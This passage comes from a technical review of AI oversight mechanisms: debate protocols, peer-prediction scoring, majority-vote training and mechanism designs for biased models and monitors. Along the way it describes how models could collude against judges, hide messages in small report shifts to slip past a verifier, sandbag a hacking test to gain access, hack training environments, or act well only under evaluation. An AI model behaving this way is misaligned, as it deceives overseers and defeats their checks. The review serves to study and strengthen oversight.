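| Original debate, 2018 | Unlimited | Optimal play gives the right answer to every question in PSPACE | Limited debaters can lose to obfuscated arguments |
| Doubly-efficient debate, 2024 | Enough to work through the full argument | An honest debater can win on each question | Alice must write out the full argument |
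| Prover-estimator debate, 2025 | Comparable to the opponent's | Few errors on average in every approximate equilibrium where Alice commits first | Alice needs stable arguments |
| Sensitivity-based debate, 2026 | Enough for Alice to answer her sub-claims and for Bob to calculate sensitivity | A true answer always wins, and each run catches a false one with probability at least 1/ρᵈ | Alice needs arguments with low sensitivity |

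Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better with the same arguments. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at each of d levels and all the questions at the bottom are different, Bob and the judge together need at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ human judgments to be right with probability at least 1 − ε, whether the claim is true or false. For three levels with a sensitivity of 4 and 90 percent reliability, this is 52 judgments. Doubly-efficient debate is consistent with the bound because, although its judge may answer only one question, Bob has to work through the whole argument, and the bound counts his queries too.

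The bound assumes human judgment is a black box. Bob and the judge can ask a question and see the answer, but can't use any knowledge of how people arrive at it. Classical proof systems become much more powerful when the verifier can look inside the computation, which for people would mean something like reading the code of human judgment. Li and colleagues think it implausible that those methods would carry over, but leave open whether some weaker assumption about judges could help.

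For now, this leaves out arguments in which every step is essential, such as long mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having the debaters write those as proofs that a computer can check, and keeping debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

### Where these theorems fit in a safety case

A theorem about equilibria is only one part of the argument that a trained system is safe. Buhl and colleagues sketch that argument for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It rests on four claims:

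1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In every approximate global equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. The error rate stays below a set limit during deployment, because training continues.
4. At that error rate, the agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

Only the second claim concerns all equilibria. The first concerns the equilibrium that training reached, and the last two concern deployment. "Global" means neither debater could do much better with any other policy, even a very different one.

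Buhl and colleagues split the second claim in two. First, the debaters' answers must match those of an imaginary exhaustive debate, in which human judges consider every argument and counterargument. Second, the exhaustive debate must usually reach the truth. The protocol theorems support the first part. The second depends on the human judges, and a bias they all share would survive in the exhaustive debate. Another weakness of prover-estimator debate is that it lacks cross-examination, so Alice might use a term in different senses in different sub-claims.

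The fourth claim depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose sabotaging a research project takes 5 bad actions out of 100, and the agent's error rate is 1 percent. If errors were independent, about 1 project in 300 would contain that many. But an agent that chose when to err could save its errors for one project and stay within the same average. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume the worst about each error and reset the agent's computing environment between projects to make coordination harder. They conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques. The later sensitivity-based protocol strengthens the second claim but doesn't supply the missing evidence for the others.

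### Two copies of one model

Developers would probably use the same model for both debaters. Irving and colleagues see this as an advantage, because an Alice much stronger than Bob could tell lies that he couldn't refute. They also suggest letting each debater read the other's internal activations, which would make intentional lies easy to discover, though not necessarily easy to refute. But two copies of the same model might coordinate against the judge.

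Zero-sum rewards remove the most obvious reason for debaters to collude. Unlike the two graders paid for agreement, debaters have no joint plan that raises both rewards. Taking turns to win doesn't help either, because the total over many debates is also fixed. Irving and colleagues warn against rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, because the game would no longer be zero-sum and the debaters could collude on lies that sounded consistent.

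This protection can fail if each copy predicts that the other will make the same choice it does. In a symmetric debate, each then expects to win half the time whether both are honest or both lie. The reward gives them no reason to prefer honesty, so even a slight preference for some outcome outside the debate could determine whether they lie. For example, two models might share a preference for a false research result to pass, which their rewards don't capture.

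The rewards also don't set the judge against the debaters. Because human time is scarce, developers would train a model to imitate human judges. Buhl and colleagues consider whether this model might collude with the system in training by misrepresenting those judges. A capable debater might also hack the training environment so that both debaters always won. Irving and colleagues hope that the other debater would win by exposing the attempt, but this works only if it does so before the hack succeeds.

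### Correct verdicts and other aims

A debater that wins with correct answers can still choose how to win. Holland and colleagues study a debater that uses this freedom to pursue a hidden aim while keeping its chance of winning acceptably high. In their example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, and a debater could prove that it is by choosing evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance as the cause. The judge reaches the right verdict but also forms a belief that the debaters weren't asked to test. Zero-sum rewards don't discourage this, because the choice of evidence doesn't affect who wins.

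In the version of doubly-efficient debate they analyze, Alice reports a probability at each step. Suppose she wants to convey one hidden bit, such as whether neglect caused the damage. She shifts all her reports slightly up if the answer is yes and down if it is no. Bob tolerates small differences because honest estimates also vary. If the shift is below 1/(16d), where d is here a precision setting of at least 150, Alice's chance of winning changes by less than 1.4 percentage points.

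Holland and colleagues prove that the information conveyed grows at least in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the shift, until most of the bit has leaked. At the largest shift the theorem allows, this takes on the order of 6 million steps, so the leak is slow in this model. It can be much faster when Alice chooses between whole answers. In another of their examples, an algorithm has to find any one of several marked entries in a list. If it searches mainly the first half to signal one value of the bit and mainly the second half to signal the other, a single correct answer can reveal most of the bit. Debates in ordinary language offer many such choices.

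As a partial fix, Holland and colleagues let Bob also challenge a persistent drift in Alice's reports. The verifier averages her errors over the last W steps, which exposes shifts as small as about 1/(d√W). An honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60 percent of the time, while an Alice who shifts her reports by at least that much wins less than 1 percent of the time. A window of 256 steps catches the largest shift that previously went unpunished, but catching shifts a tenth as large requires a window 100 times longer and correspondingly more work from the verifier. The test covers only the average error, so if Alice raised half her reports and lowered the other half in a prearranged pattern, her errors would cancel out and a reader who knew the pattern could still recover the message.

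## Models that grade each other or themselves

Unlike debate, which still needs a judge who can settle the last step, peer scoring compares graders' reports only with each other. It can reward honesty when graders have separate, imperfect evidence, because each grader's evidence then helps predict the others' reports.

### How one report can test another

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) developed this idea for customers who rate products, and called it peer prediction. In its example, a product is equally likely to be good or poor. A good product pleases 85 percent of customers and a poor one pleases 45 percent. Two customers' experiences are correlated because both depend on the product's quality. A pleased customer should therefore expect a 71 percent chance that the next customer will be pleased, and a disappointed customer should expect a 54 percent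 chance.

Paying customers to agree with each other would fail here. Even a disappointed customer thinks the next one will probably be pleased, so "pleased" is the report most likely to match. Miller and colleagues instead pay each customer according to how good a forecast their report produces. The customer reports only their own experience, and the designer, who knows the percentages, uses that report to forecast another customer's. The forecast chance of "pleased" is 71 percent after a "pleased" report and 54 percent after a "disappointed" one.

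To calculate the payment, the designer uses a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people earn the most on average when the forecast matches what they really believe. One such rule pays the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. If the other customer is honest, a disappointed customer can expect:

- from the truth, 0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = −0.69
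- from a false "pleased", 0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 = −0.75

Telling the truth pays more, and the designer can add a constant to make the payments positive, or multiply them to make careful rating worth the effort, without changing which report is best. Honesty is an equilibrium whenever different experiences lead to different forecasts, and Miller and colleagues show that this condition fails only by coincidence.

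But the calculation assumed that the other customer reports honestly. If the other customer always reports "pleased", a "pleased" report scores ln 0.71 = −0.34 and a "disappointed" one scores ln 0.54 = −0.62. Everyone reporting "pleased" is therefore also an equilibrium. It scores higher than honesty (−0.34 per report, compared with an average of −0.63) because the rule rewards predicting the other report, and a report that never changes is easy to predict.

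The designer also has to know how the experiences are correlated. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating this from past ratings. They warn that customers who have relevant information that the designer doesn't might distort their reports to get a better forecast, and they propose letting customers report that information too.

### Three bad equilibria in a game between two models

Bergemann and colleagues use peer scoring to control what AI agents do as well as what they report. In their example, the state is 1 or 0 with equal probability, and two models each receive a private signal. In state 1, both observe H. In state 0, one of them, chosen at random, observes L and the other observes H. The human gets a payoff of 1 if both models take the action that matches the state, and 0 otherwise. Each model prefers action 1 in either state.

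Both models report what they observed. If both report H, the mechanism prescribes action 1, and otherwise it prescribes action 0. Disobeying brings an unlimited penalty, and the reward for obeying cancels the model's preference for action 1. That leaves only the peer score, which follows a quadratic rule and equals twice the probability the forecast gave to the partner's actual report, minus the sum of the squares of the forecast's probabilities.

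A model that observed H should expect its partner to have observed H with probability 2/3. A model that observed L can be certain of it. These forecasts give the following scores:

| | Partner reports H | Partner reports L |
|---|---|---|
| Model reports H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Model reports L | 1 | −1 |

Let x be the probability that the partner reports H. On average, reporting H earns 1/9 + 2x/3 and reporting L earns 2x − 1. These are equal when x is 5/6, so H is better below that value and L is better above it.

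If the partner is honest, a model that observed H has x = 2/3, so it reports H and earns 5/9. A model that observed L has x = 1, so it reports L and earns 1. Each model observes H with probability 3/4, so an honest model earns 3/4 × 5/9 + 1/4 × 1 = 2/3 on average. Both reports are H exactly when the state is 1, so the human gets 1.

The same threshold of 5/6 implies equilibria that Bergemann and colleagues don't discuss. Suppose one model always reports H and the other always reports L. The first faces x = 0, so its best report is H, and the second faces x = 1, so its best report is L. They earn 1/9 and 1 respectively, and either would earn less by switching. The mechanism always prescribes action 0, which is right half the time, so the human gets 1/2.

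Suppose each model reports H with probability 5/6, whatever it observed. Its partner is then exactly at the threshold and cannot gain by reporting differently. Each model earns 2 × 5/6 − 1 = 2/3, as much as it would by being honest. The mechanism prescribes action 1 with probability 25/36 regardless of the state, so the human again gets 1/2.

A third equilibrium is even worse for the human. Models that observed L always report H, and models that observed H report H three times in four. For a model that observed H, x = 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 = 5/6, so it is indifferent between the two reports. For a model that observed L, x = 3/4, so it prefers to report H. The two reports are both H more often in state 0 (3/4 of the time) than in state 1 (9/16), so the human gets only 13/32, or about 0.41.

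Bergemann and colleagues multiply the scores by a constant large enough to outweigh the models' other preferences, but this doesn't change the threshold of 5/6. They show more generally that peer scoring can make any feasible rule an equilibrium outcome when models with different information or goals also have different beliefs about their partners. This is partial implementation, which means other equilibria can remain, as they do in the example with only two models and two reports.

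### Comparing agreement across several tasks

One fix is to score graders across many answers. In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed rewarding graders for how often their verdicts match on the same answer, minus how often they match on two different answers. Graders that approve everything always match in both cases, so they earn nothing.

Two honest graders who each independently misjudge one answer in ten give the same verdict on an answer 82 percent of the time. If 70 percent of the answers are correct, each grader approves 66 percent of all answers, so their verdicts on two different answers match with probability 0.66² + 0.34², or 55 percent. The reward for honesty is the difference, 0.27, while the reward for approving everything is 0 because the verdicts always match in both cases. A plain reward for agreement would be 0.82 for honesty and 1 for approving everything.

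Victor Shnayder and colleagues extended the method in 2016 to more than two possible reports. Yuqing Kong and Grant Schoenebeck developed a more general approach that rewards the mutual information between two graders' reports, a measure of how much one report reveals about the other. Distorting or simplifying the evidence cannot increase mutual information, so no other way of reporting the same evidence earns a higher reward than honesty.

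Even with this guarantee, approving everything remains an equilibrium, because if one grader approves everything, the other earns 0 whatever it does. Two graders that both invert the truth earn 0.27, the same as two honest graders. A few answers with known verdicts would be enough to tell the honest graders from the inverting ones.

A bigger problem is that the guarantee compares honesty only with other ways of reporting the same evidence, while graders can also see features unrelated to correctness. Suppose half the answers are longer than 200 words, length is unrelated to correctness, and both graders measure it perfectly. If both approve the long answers, their verdicts always match when they grade the same answer and match half the time when they grade different ones, so they earn 0.50. Honest graders would earn only 0.42 even if they never made a mistake.

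Grading by length is also an equilibrium, because a grader that judges correctness while its partner judges length earns 0. The method favors features that both graders detect reliably and that split the answers about evenly.

### A partner that might be honest

Milionis, Ernstberger and colleagues (2025) suggest another repair in *Incentive-Compatible Recovery from Manipulated Signals, with Applications to Decentralized Physical Infrastructure*. They study networks in which a participant reports a fact about itself, such as a server's location, and several observers report related measurements. They state that if there is even a small chance that one observer is honest regardless of reward, the truthful equilibrium is the only one. If the same were true of AI graders, a developer could get full implementation by occasionally including one trusted grader.

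The proof doesn't seem to establish this. Its argument is that dishonest observers earn less than they would in the truthful equilibrium, but ruling out a bad equilibrium requires showing that an observer gains by becoming honest while the others stay dishonest.

A false consensus appears to survive in their own mechanism. Each observer gets a bonus of 1 if all the observers name the same value for the source's fact. Suppose there are at least three observers, one of them has a 1 percent chance of being honest, and the rest always name the same false value. An observer that names the false value gets the bonus at least 99 percent of the time. One that names the true value never gets it, because at least one other observer names the false one.

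The game between two models gives a similar result. Suppose each model is honest with probability ε, and otherwise one always reports H and the other always reports L. When the second model observes H, it expects its partner to report H with probability 1 − ε/3. Reporting L remains its best choice as long as that probability is at least 5/6, so the bad equilibrium persists unless each model is honest more than half the time. The chance that a partner is honest works like a random check, which must be frequent enough to outweigh the reward for coordinating with a dishonest partner.

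Milionis and colleagues also examine collusion between the source and some of the observers. They prove that truthful reporting is then possible only if the remaining observers' measurements could in principle identify the source's fact. Adding observers to the colluding group doesn't help, because the mechanism has to rely on evidence from outside that group.

### What people did when paid by peer prediction

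Miller and colleagues' method leaves open which equilibrium people will choose. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues tested this in 2014 with 1,988 players on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In each round, every player in a group received one candy from the same house. There were two types of house, and players didn't know which type theirs was. One type gave out 20 percent M&M's and 80 percent gummy bears, while the other gave out 70 percent M&M's and 30 percent gummy bears. Each player then told a clown which candy they had received, and the clown paid them based on how their report compared with the others'.

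The researchers tried four peer-scoring rules, each in just over 100 games. Honesty was an equilibrium under all of them. Groups of three or four played 20 or 30 rounds and could see each other's earlier reports, but couldn't talk.

| Payment rule | Games that settled on honesty | Games that settled on another equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone reporting M&M's pays most | About 5% | About 46%, all reporting M&M's |
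| Matching on either candy pays the same | Under 4% | About 36%, all reporting gummy bears |
| Unanimous reports are not equilibria | None | About 11%, reporting almost at random |
| Unanimous reports pay much less than honesty | None | Under 2% |

Under the first rule, honest reporting paid an average of $0.91 a round, while unanimous reports of M&M's paid $1.50. Under the second, players tended to report gummy bears, the more common candy overall. The last two rules largely prevented unanimous reports but did not make players honest. Under the fourth, honest reporting would have paid an average of $0.50 and unanimous reports $0.15, but players settled on neither and averaged $0.57.

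In a fifth version, the researchers paid a flat $0.90 a round, and two thirds of players told the truth throughout. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm when telling the truth takes no more effort than acting strategically. The comparison is imperfect because the players with flat pay also played alone and never saw anyone else's reports. Still, the results under the fourth rule show that making the obvious bad equilibria unattractive may not lead people to the good one.

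### Peer prediction with language models

Applying peer prediction to free-form answers is harder because no designer can list the probability of every possible answer. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Tianyi Alex Qiu, Micah Carroll and Cameron Allen use a small language model, the expert, to supply the probabilities. The expert estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first without seeing another participant's answer and then after seeing it. The second participant's score is

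ln P(first answer | second answer) − ln P(first answer)

If seeing the second answer raises the expert's estimate of the first answer's probability from 10 to 40 percent, the model that wrote the second answer earns ln 4, or about 1.39. An answer that makes the other harder to predict earns a negative score. The idea is that a model which understands a question can help the expert predict even other models' mistakes.

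Qiu and colleagues' training experiment used four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instructed to deceive, and SmolLM-135M, a model about one sixtieth the size, as the expert. They drew on a set of 37,079 questions in 85 subjects. They first made a model less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers, then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer with the higher peer score in each pair. This recovered most of the lost accuracy without using any correct answers, and it worked better than asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly.

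Small experts also tended to detect deception better than large ones. When two copies of Qwen2.5-7B answered the same questions, one honestly and one deceptively, an expert with 0.5 billion parameters gave the honest copy the higher score on 80 percent of questions, while one with 3 billion parameters did so on only 44 percent. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a strong expert can work out much of the answer alone, so its prediction depends less on another model's answer, and a misleading answer lowers that model's score less.

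In another test, with models of several sizes, scores from 3- and 7-billion-parameter experts were negatively correlated with correctness. A developer would therefore need some checked answers to choose the right expert, as Qiu and colleagues recommend. By subject, the correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge. Mathematics answers are also among the easier ones to check by other means.

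The training result is less informative about bad equilibria. Three of the four copies that produced the answers were not instructed to deceive, so a misleading answer was usually paired with an honest one. The researchers also collected all the pairs in advance, so the models could not adapt to one another over many rounds and learn to earn high reward by telling the same lie.

Qiu and colleagues varied the number of deceptive copies in a separate test. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive copies outscored honest ones once they made up at least half of a group of four. With a 360-million-parameter expert, a deceptive copy would on average have scored higher if it alone had switched to honesty, even when three of the four were deceptive. This result is encouraging because an equilibrium depends on whether any one copy can gain by switching alone. But the deceptive copies were only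 following instructions to mislead. Models that had learned to maximize the score could choose lies that made one another's answers easy to predict, and the paper's theorems don't cover collusion.

The theorem that honesty earns at least as much reward as any other equilibrium assumes that all the models have the same beliefs about how their answers are related. A second theorem allows different beliefs if the pool of models is large and diverse, but it shows only that honesty is approximately an equilibrium. It doesn't guarantee that honesty earns at least as much reward as the other equilibria.

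### A model that votes on its own answers

Majority-vote training gives the agreement reward to a single model when its answer to a question matches its own most common answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, on a single question, the answer that was most likely at the start comes to dominate. Hwang and Hwang found a similar result when exploration is weak.

Suppose a model gives the right answer 40 percent of the time, one particular wrong answer 45 percent, and various other answers 15 percent. With 32 attempts, the wrong answer wins the vote about 58 percent of the time and the right one about 34 percent, and the rest are ties. The wrong answer therefore gets more reward on average, so training makes it more common and more likely to win the next vote. If the 40 and 45 percent were swapped, the same process would train the model to give the right answer.

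*From the Inside Out* (2026) tracked majority-vote training in Qwen2.5-7B on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Agreement among the model's answers rose much faster than it did when rewards were based on the correct answers, but accuracy didn't improve to match.

Rahman and colleagues give examples of the collapse to a single answer for every question, from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 training steps on science questions. When asked about a sugar solution, the model correctly worked out that the solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar. When asked for the maximum speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula. But its final answers no longer depended on its reasoning. It answered 0 both times, and received full reward because all its other attempts also ended in 0.

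Shafayat and colleagues suspect that this collapse is more likely with large, difficult training sets. With a stream of new questions, the model keeps earning reward for any shortcut that produces agreement, and when the questions are hard, giving one fixed answer is easier to learn than solving them. When they trained a model on just the 30 problems of AIME 2024, it settled on one answer per problem and accuracy didn't collapse. Once its answers to a problem all agreed, the reward no longer pushed it to change. Training on the easiest third of a set of about 17,000 problems also prevented the collapse, even after three passes. They could select these problems without knowing the correct answers, by choosing the ones on which the model's answers already agreed most often.

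*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes other safeguards that change the vote. One looks for signs that correct answers are disappearing from the vote and intervenes before a wrong majority takes hold. Another also rewards agreement across differently worded versions of a question and uses a second, more slowly changing copy of the model as a teacher. The survey concludes that consensus gives no independent guarantee of correctness.

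Dasgupta and Ghosh's idea would help against the collapse to a single answer. If we subtract how often the model's answers match across different questions, a model that always answers 0 gets no reward. But a model could still get a high reward by copying the last number in each question. It would always give the same answer to the same question and usually give different answers to different questions, so it would probably get more reward than a model that tried to solve the problems and sometimes made mistakes.

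Shafayat and colleagues tried a simpler change. They took the majority votes once, from the original model, and used them as fixed labels. Always answering 0 then earns a reward only on questions where the original vote was 0, so training no longer favors that shortcut. Training became much more stable and reached about the same accuracy as the version with changing votes. The model still learns whatever errors the original votes contained, but it can't make the labels worse.

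Early gains are weak evidence that the model is learning much from the votes. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* points out that gains in this kind of training can also come from test questions the model has already seen, or even from rewards that have little to do with correctness. And reinforcement learning may mostly sharpen what a model can already do.

A small number of correct answers can show when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1 percent of the 17,000 problems (about 170) and checked the model's accuracy on them as it trained. Accuracy peaked at almost the same step on these problems as on the other tests, so stopping there kept most of the improvement.

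## Reward designs that cover every equilibrium

Peer scoring can make honesty an equilibrium, but it usually leaves dishonest equilibria in place. A few recent proposals are designed to rule those out, but each requires an extra assumption about the models' objectives, how the models differ from one another, or which player commits first.

### Models with unknown goals and abilities

Two of these designs come from Bergemann and colleagues. In their framework, the developer doesn't know a model's type, which consists of its preferences, the actions it can carry out and the information it has. The developer commits in advance to rewards that depend on what the model reports and does. The model then maximizes the sum of this reward and its own preferences. The developer can forbid an action by setting its reward to minus infinity.

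A report can be anything the model does before deployment that affects how the developer treats it later, such as a test score. Suppose a company gives a coding model access to its servers only if it fails a hacking test. A model that can hack could fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, but a model that can't hack can't pass. Bergemann and colleagues therefore assume that models can hide abilities but not fake them.

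The rewards have to make the model report honestly and then follow its instructions. They also have to deter it from combining the two kinds of misbehavior, for example by failing the test in order to get access and then using that access to hack.

Whether testing helps depends on how ability and bias are related. In a simple model of sandbagging, Bergemann and colleagues find that if more capable models are less biased, the developer can do as well as if it already knew each model's ability and bias. If more capable models are more biased, the developer can do no better than give every model the same set of permitted actions, so testing doesn't help.

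The general results in Bergemann and colleagues' paper are limited to partial implementation, but two of its worked examples go beyond that. The general results in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026), which covers agents that report and act repeatedly, are also limited to partial implementation.

### Two models that correct each other's bias

Suppose two models, A and B, each set a budget for the same project, in millions of dollars. Both have access to the right budget, θ, but the company doesn't. A's payoff is highest when it sets θ + 1 and B's is highest when it sets θ − 1, and each payoff falls with the square of the distance from that optimum. The company wants both budgets to equal θ, and its loss is the sum of the two squared errors. If the models act separately, that loss is 1 + 1 = 2.

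Now the company penalizes each model by 4.5 times the squared difference between the two budgets. If A's error is x and B's is y, A's payoff is −(x − 1)² − 4.5(x − y)². A's best response is x = (1 + 4.5y)/5.5, and B's is y = (−1 + 4.5x)/5.5. The only solution is x = 0.1 and y = −0.1, so the company's loss falls to 0.02.

The equilibrium is unique because each model only partly matches changes in the other's budget. If B raises its budget by 1, A's best response rises by about 0.82, since A's payoff also depends on its own target. If the models' payoffs depended only on the charge, A would match B exactly and any two equal budgets would be an equilibrium, just as any shared verdict was for the two graders rewarded for agreeing. The models' own preferences depend on θ, which ties the outcome to the truth.

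The charge of 4.5 is a special case of the rewards that Bergemann and colleagues construct. The company doesn't need to know how biased the models are, only how their biases are linked. If A's bias is b₁, then B's must be f(b₁), where f is a known, continuous, decreasing function with f(0) = 0. The company chooses a small number η, which is 0.1 in the example. In equilibrium, B's action minus A's is η(b₂ − b₁). The function f allows only one pair of biases with that difference, so the rewards can be shaped to correct both. The remaining loss is

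L = (η²/2)(b₂ − b₁)²

With biases of 1 and −1, this is (0.01/2) × 4 = 0.02. The company can make the loss as small as it likes by reducing η. It doesn't need to know θ, because the rewards depend only on the difference between the actions.

A smaller η brings the exact equilibrium closer to the truth, but it also turns much worse outcomes into approximate equilibria. Suppose both models set the budget 1 too high, as A prefers, which again gives the company a loss of 2. A can't gain by changing its budget. If only B changed its budget, it could gain 0.73 with η at 0.1, but only 0.08 with η at 0.01, because the penalty for disagreeing is much higher.

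The design also fails if the biases aren't linked in the way the company expects. With the charge in the example, the models' average error always equals their average bias. If both have a bias of 1, the game's only equilibrium is still for both to set θ + 1, which incurs no charge and leaves the company with a loss of 2. If the biases are 1 and −0.5, the loss can't fall below 0.125, however small η is. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of reward can't achieve the ideal outcome when the biases could be any pair of numbers, and they leave open what the best reward would then be. This is a serious limitation for a developer that uses two copies of one base model, since the copies are more likely to share a bias than to have opposite ones.

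### A menu of rewards for a biased monitor

Bergemann and colleagues also consider a weak model, the monitor, that oversees a stronger one, the actor. The right action θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The actor learns θ but has a bias b, so it wants to choose θ + b. The monitor never learns θ but knows b, perhaps from reading the actor's reasoning. The monitor has its own bias, w, and wants the actor to choose θ + w.

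The human has to decide how much power to give the monitor. The monitor could approve or reject the actor, and if it rejects the actor, the action is fixed at 0.5. It could instead choose which actions to permit, or choose the actor's rewards. The table gives the human's average squared error when the monitor's bias is 0.1.

| What the monitor can do | Actor's bias is 0.3 | Actor has no bias |
|---|---|---|
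| Approve or reject the actor | 0.090 | 0 |
| Choose the permitted actions | 0.063 | 0.003 |
| Choose any rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Choose from a fixed menu of rewards | 0 | 0 |

A monitor that can choose any rewards will penalize the actor by 2(b − w) per unit of action, which makes the actor choose exactly θ + w. This helps when the actor is much more biased than the monitor, but it gives an unbiased actor the monitor's bias.

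The menu avoids this by limiting the monitor to one reward schedule for each bias the actor might have. The schedule for a bias of 0.3 subtracts 0.6 from the actor's reward per unit of action, which exactly cancels that bias. It permits every action from 0 to 1 and two extreme actions that are never right. If the monitor's bias is at most 0.1 in either direction, the extreme actions can be 1.6 and −0.6. These actions get the usual deduction but also a bonus of 0.36.

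Suppose the actor's bias is 0.3. If the monitor picks the matching schedule, the actor chooses θ and the monitor's average loss is 0.01. The schedule for 0.2 would leave the actor with a bias of 0.1, the same as the monitor's, but would raise the monitor's average loss to 0.03. This is because the actor would want an action above 1 whenever θ is above 0.9, which happens 10 percent of the time, and the bonus would then make it jump to 1.6. If the monitor instead overstated the actor's bias, the actor would jump to −0.6 when θ was low.

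Bergemann and colleagues prove that the monitor loses more than it gains from any false choice, as long as its bias is within the known limit. The monitor then has a single best choice, and the actor has a single best response to it except when θ is exactly 0 or 1. Every subgame-perfect equilibrium therefore gives the right action. The result doesn't extend to every Nash equilibrium, because the actor could threaten to choose 1.6 unless the monitor picked the schedule for 0.2. That threat is empty, like the buyer's threat to refuse a counter-offer in Aghion and colleagues' contract.

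The actor almost never takes an extreme action in the intended equilibrium, but the threat of one works only if the actor is able to take it. If a safety filter blocked the action 1.6, the monitor would lose almost nothing by picking the schedule for 0.2. So if the right payment to a supplier is anywhere from $0 to $1 million, the developer has to let the actor pay $1.6 million.

Even an honest monitor could trigger this by accident. If its estimate of the actor's bias is off by 0.05, the actor takes an extreme action 5 percent of the time and the human's average loss is 0.022. A monitor with the same error that could choose rewards freely would cause an average loss of 0.0125, assuming it is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate the bias.

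The menu can also backfire if the developer sets the limit on the monitor's bias too low. Suppose the actor's bias is 0.3, the menu has a schedule for every bias from 0 to 0.3, and the developer assumes the monitor's bias is at most 0.1. If the monitor's bias is actually 0.3, it does best by understating the actor's bias by about 0.17. This leads to an action of 1.6 about 17 percent of the time, but brings the result closer to the monitor's preferred outcome the rest of the time. A more extreme action would deter this monitor but would also do more harm whenever the monitor made a mistake.

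### Competition among misaligned advisers

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who can get advice from several AI systems, none of which shares the user's goals. Its example is a doctor whose AI advisers want patients to get good treatment but also favor their sponsors' drugs.

Suppose drug 1 is the better of two drugs for 60 percent of patients. The doctor gets 1 point for prescribing the right one. Each adviser gets the same point, plus 2 points if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug and minus 2 if the doctor prescribes the other one. Neither adviser's goals are close to the doctor's, but their biases cancel, so the average of their payoffs equals the doctor's payoff.

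If both advisers give useless advice, the doctor always prescribes drug 1 and is right 60 percent of the time. The adviser sponsored by the maker of drug 2 then gets 0.6 − 2 = −1.4 on average. If it switched to full honesty, the doctor would follow its advice and prescribe drug 2 to 40 percent of patients, and the adviser would get 1 − 1.2 + 0.8 = 0.6. Useless advice from both is therefore not an equilibrium.

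The general condition is that some weighted average of the advisers' payoffs comes close to the user's payoff. If uᵢ(a, y) is adviser i's payoff from action a in state y, and u(a, y) is the user's, there must be weights wᵢ ≥ 0 that add up to 1 and a constant c such that, for every action and state,

|Σᵢ wᵢuᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

Apart from a constant, the user's payoff function is close to a weighted average of the advisers' payoff functions. The user doesn't have to know the weights.

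The clearest result concerns a user who evaluates all the advisers and then relies only on the best one. Collina and colleagues prove that, in every Nash equilibrium among the advisers, the user gets at least what a perfectly aligned adviser would provide, minus 2ε. The proof assumes that the user gets less than this in some equilibrium and derives a contradiction:

1. Any adviser could switch to the advice that a perfectly aligned adviser would give. The user would then choose that adviser.
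2. The original strategies were an equilibrium, so no adviser prefers the outcome of such a switch.
3. The weighted average of the advisers' payoffs is therefore no higher after the switch than before.
4. That average tracks the user's payoff to within ε in both cases, so the switch can't improve the user's payoff by more than 2ε. This contradicts the assumption.

The same limit applies to a user who consults all the advisers at once, provided that a perfectly aligned adviser could lead the user to exactly the right action. Collina and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for cases where such an adviser could only help the user estimate the value of each action. This guarantee requires the user to report their beliefs truthfully and to choose somewhat randomly between actions that seem about equally good. The user's information must also become less valuable once the user knows what the advisers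 know, and the advisers' information must become less valuable once the user's is known.

These results avoid the babbling equilibrium because the advisers commit to how they will respond before the user chooses whom to trust. A deployed model with fixed weights commits in this sense, but the user also has to know how good its advice will be, which in practice they would have to learn from an evaluation. A model that could recognize the evaluation might give good advice only until the user had chosen it, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

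The advisers also have to respond to one another. In an example from Collina and colleagues, a judge hears from a prosecutor and a defense lawyer, and the defendant is guilty with probability two thirds. The judge's payoff is the sum of the lawyers' payoffs, so the convex hull condition holds. But suppose each lawyer plans as if the other didn't exist. The prosecutor then reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defense lawyer calls every innocent defendant innocent, and half the guilty ones too. Guilt and innocence are then equally likely when the lawyer says "innocent", and the judge acquits when the chances are even. The judge is wrong one time in three, the same as if the judge had convicted everyone without hearing evidence.

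To see whether the convex hull condition is realistic, Collina and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini score 1,000 ethical scenarios, using one prompt to represent the user and 100 rephrased versions to represent the advisers. The best weighted average of the advisers' scores had a mean squared error about 52 percent lower than the best single adviser's. For movie ratings, where the target was the average rating from real people, the reduction was about 71 percent, but an unweighted average did worse than the best single adviser. On opinion surveys, weighted combinations of different language models' answers also came closer to individual people's answers than any single model's did.

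These tests support the idea that a combination can be better aligned than any of its members. However, they measure average error, while the condition limits the largest error over all actions and states. The ethics test was also relatively easy because the same model represented the user and all the advisers.

Collina and colleagues also calculate how many advisers are enough to satisfy the condition if each adviser's payoff equals the user's payoff plus independent random errors that average zero. With 10 actions, 10 states and ε = 0.05, about 1,660 advisers are enough with 95 percent probability. Errors that all the advisers share would not average out, no matter how many advisers there were. For example, if every company trained its models to keep users talking, no weighted average of the models' payoffs would remove that bias.

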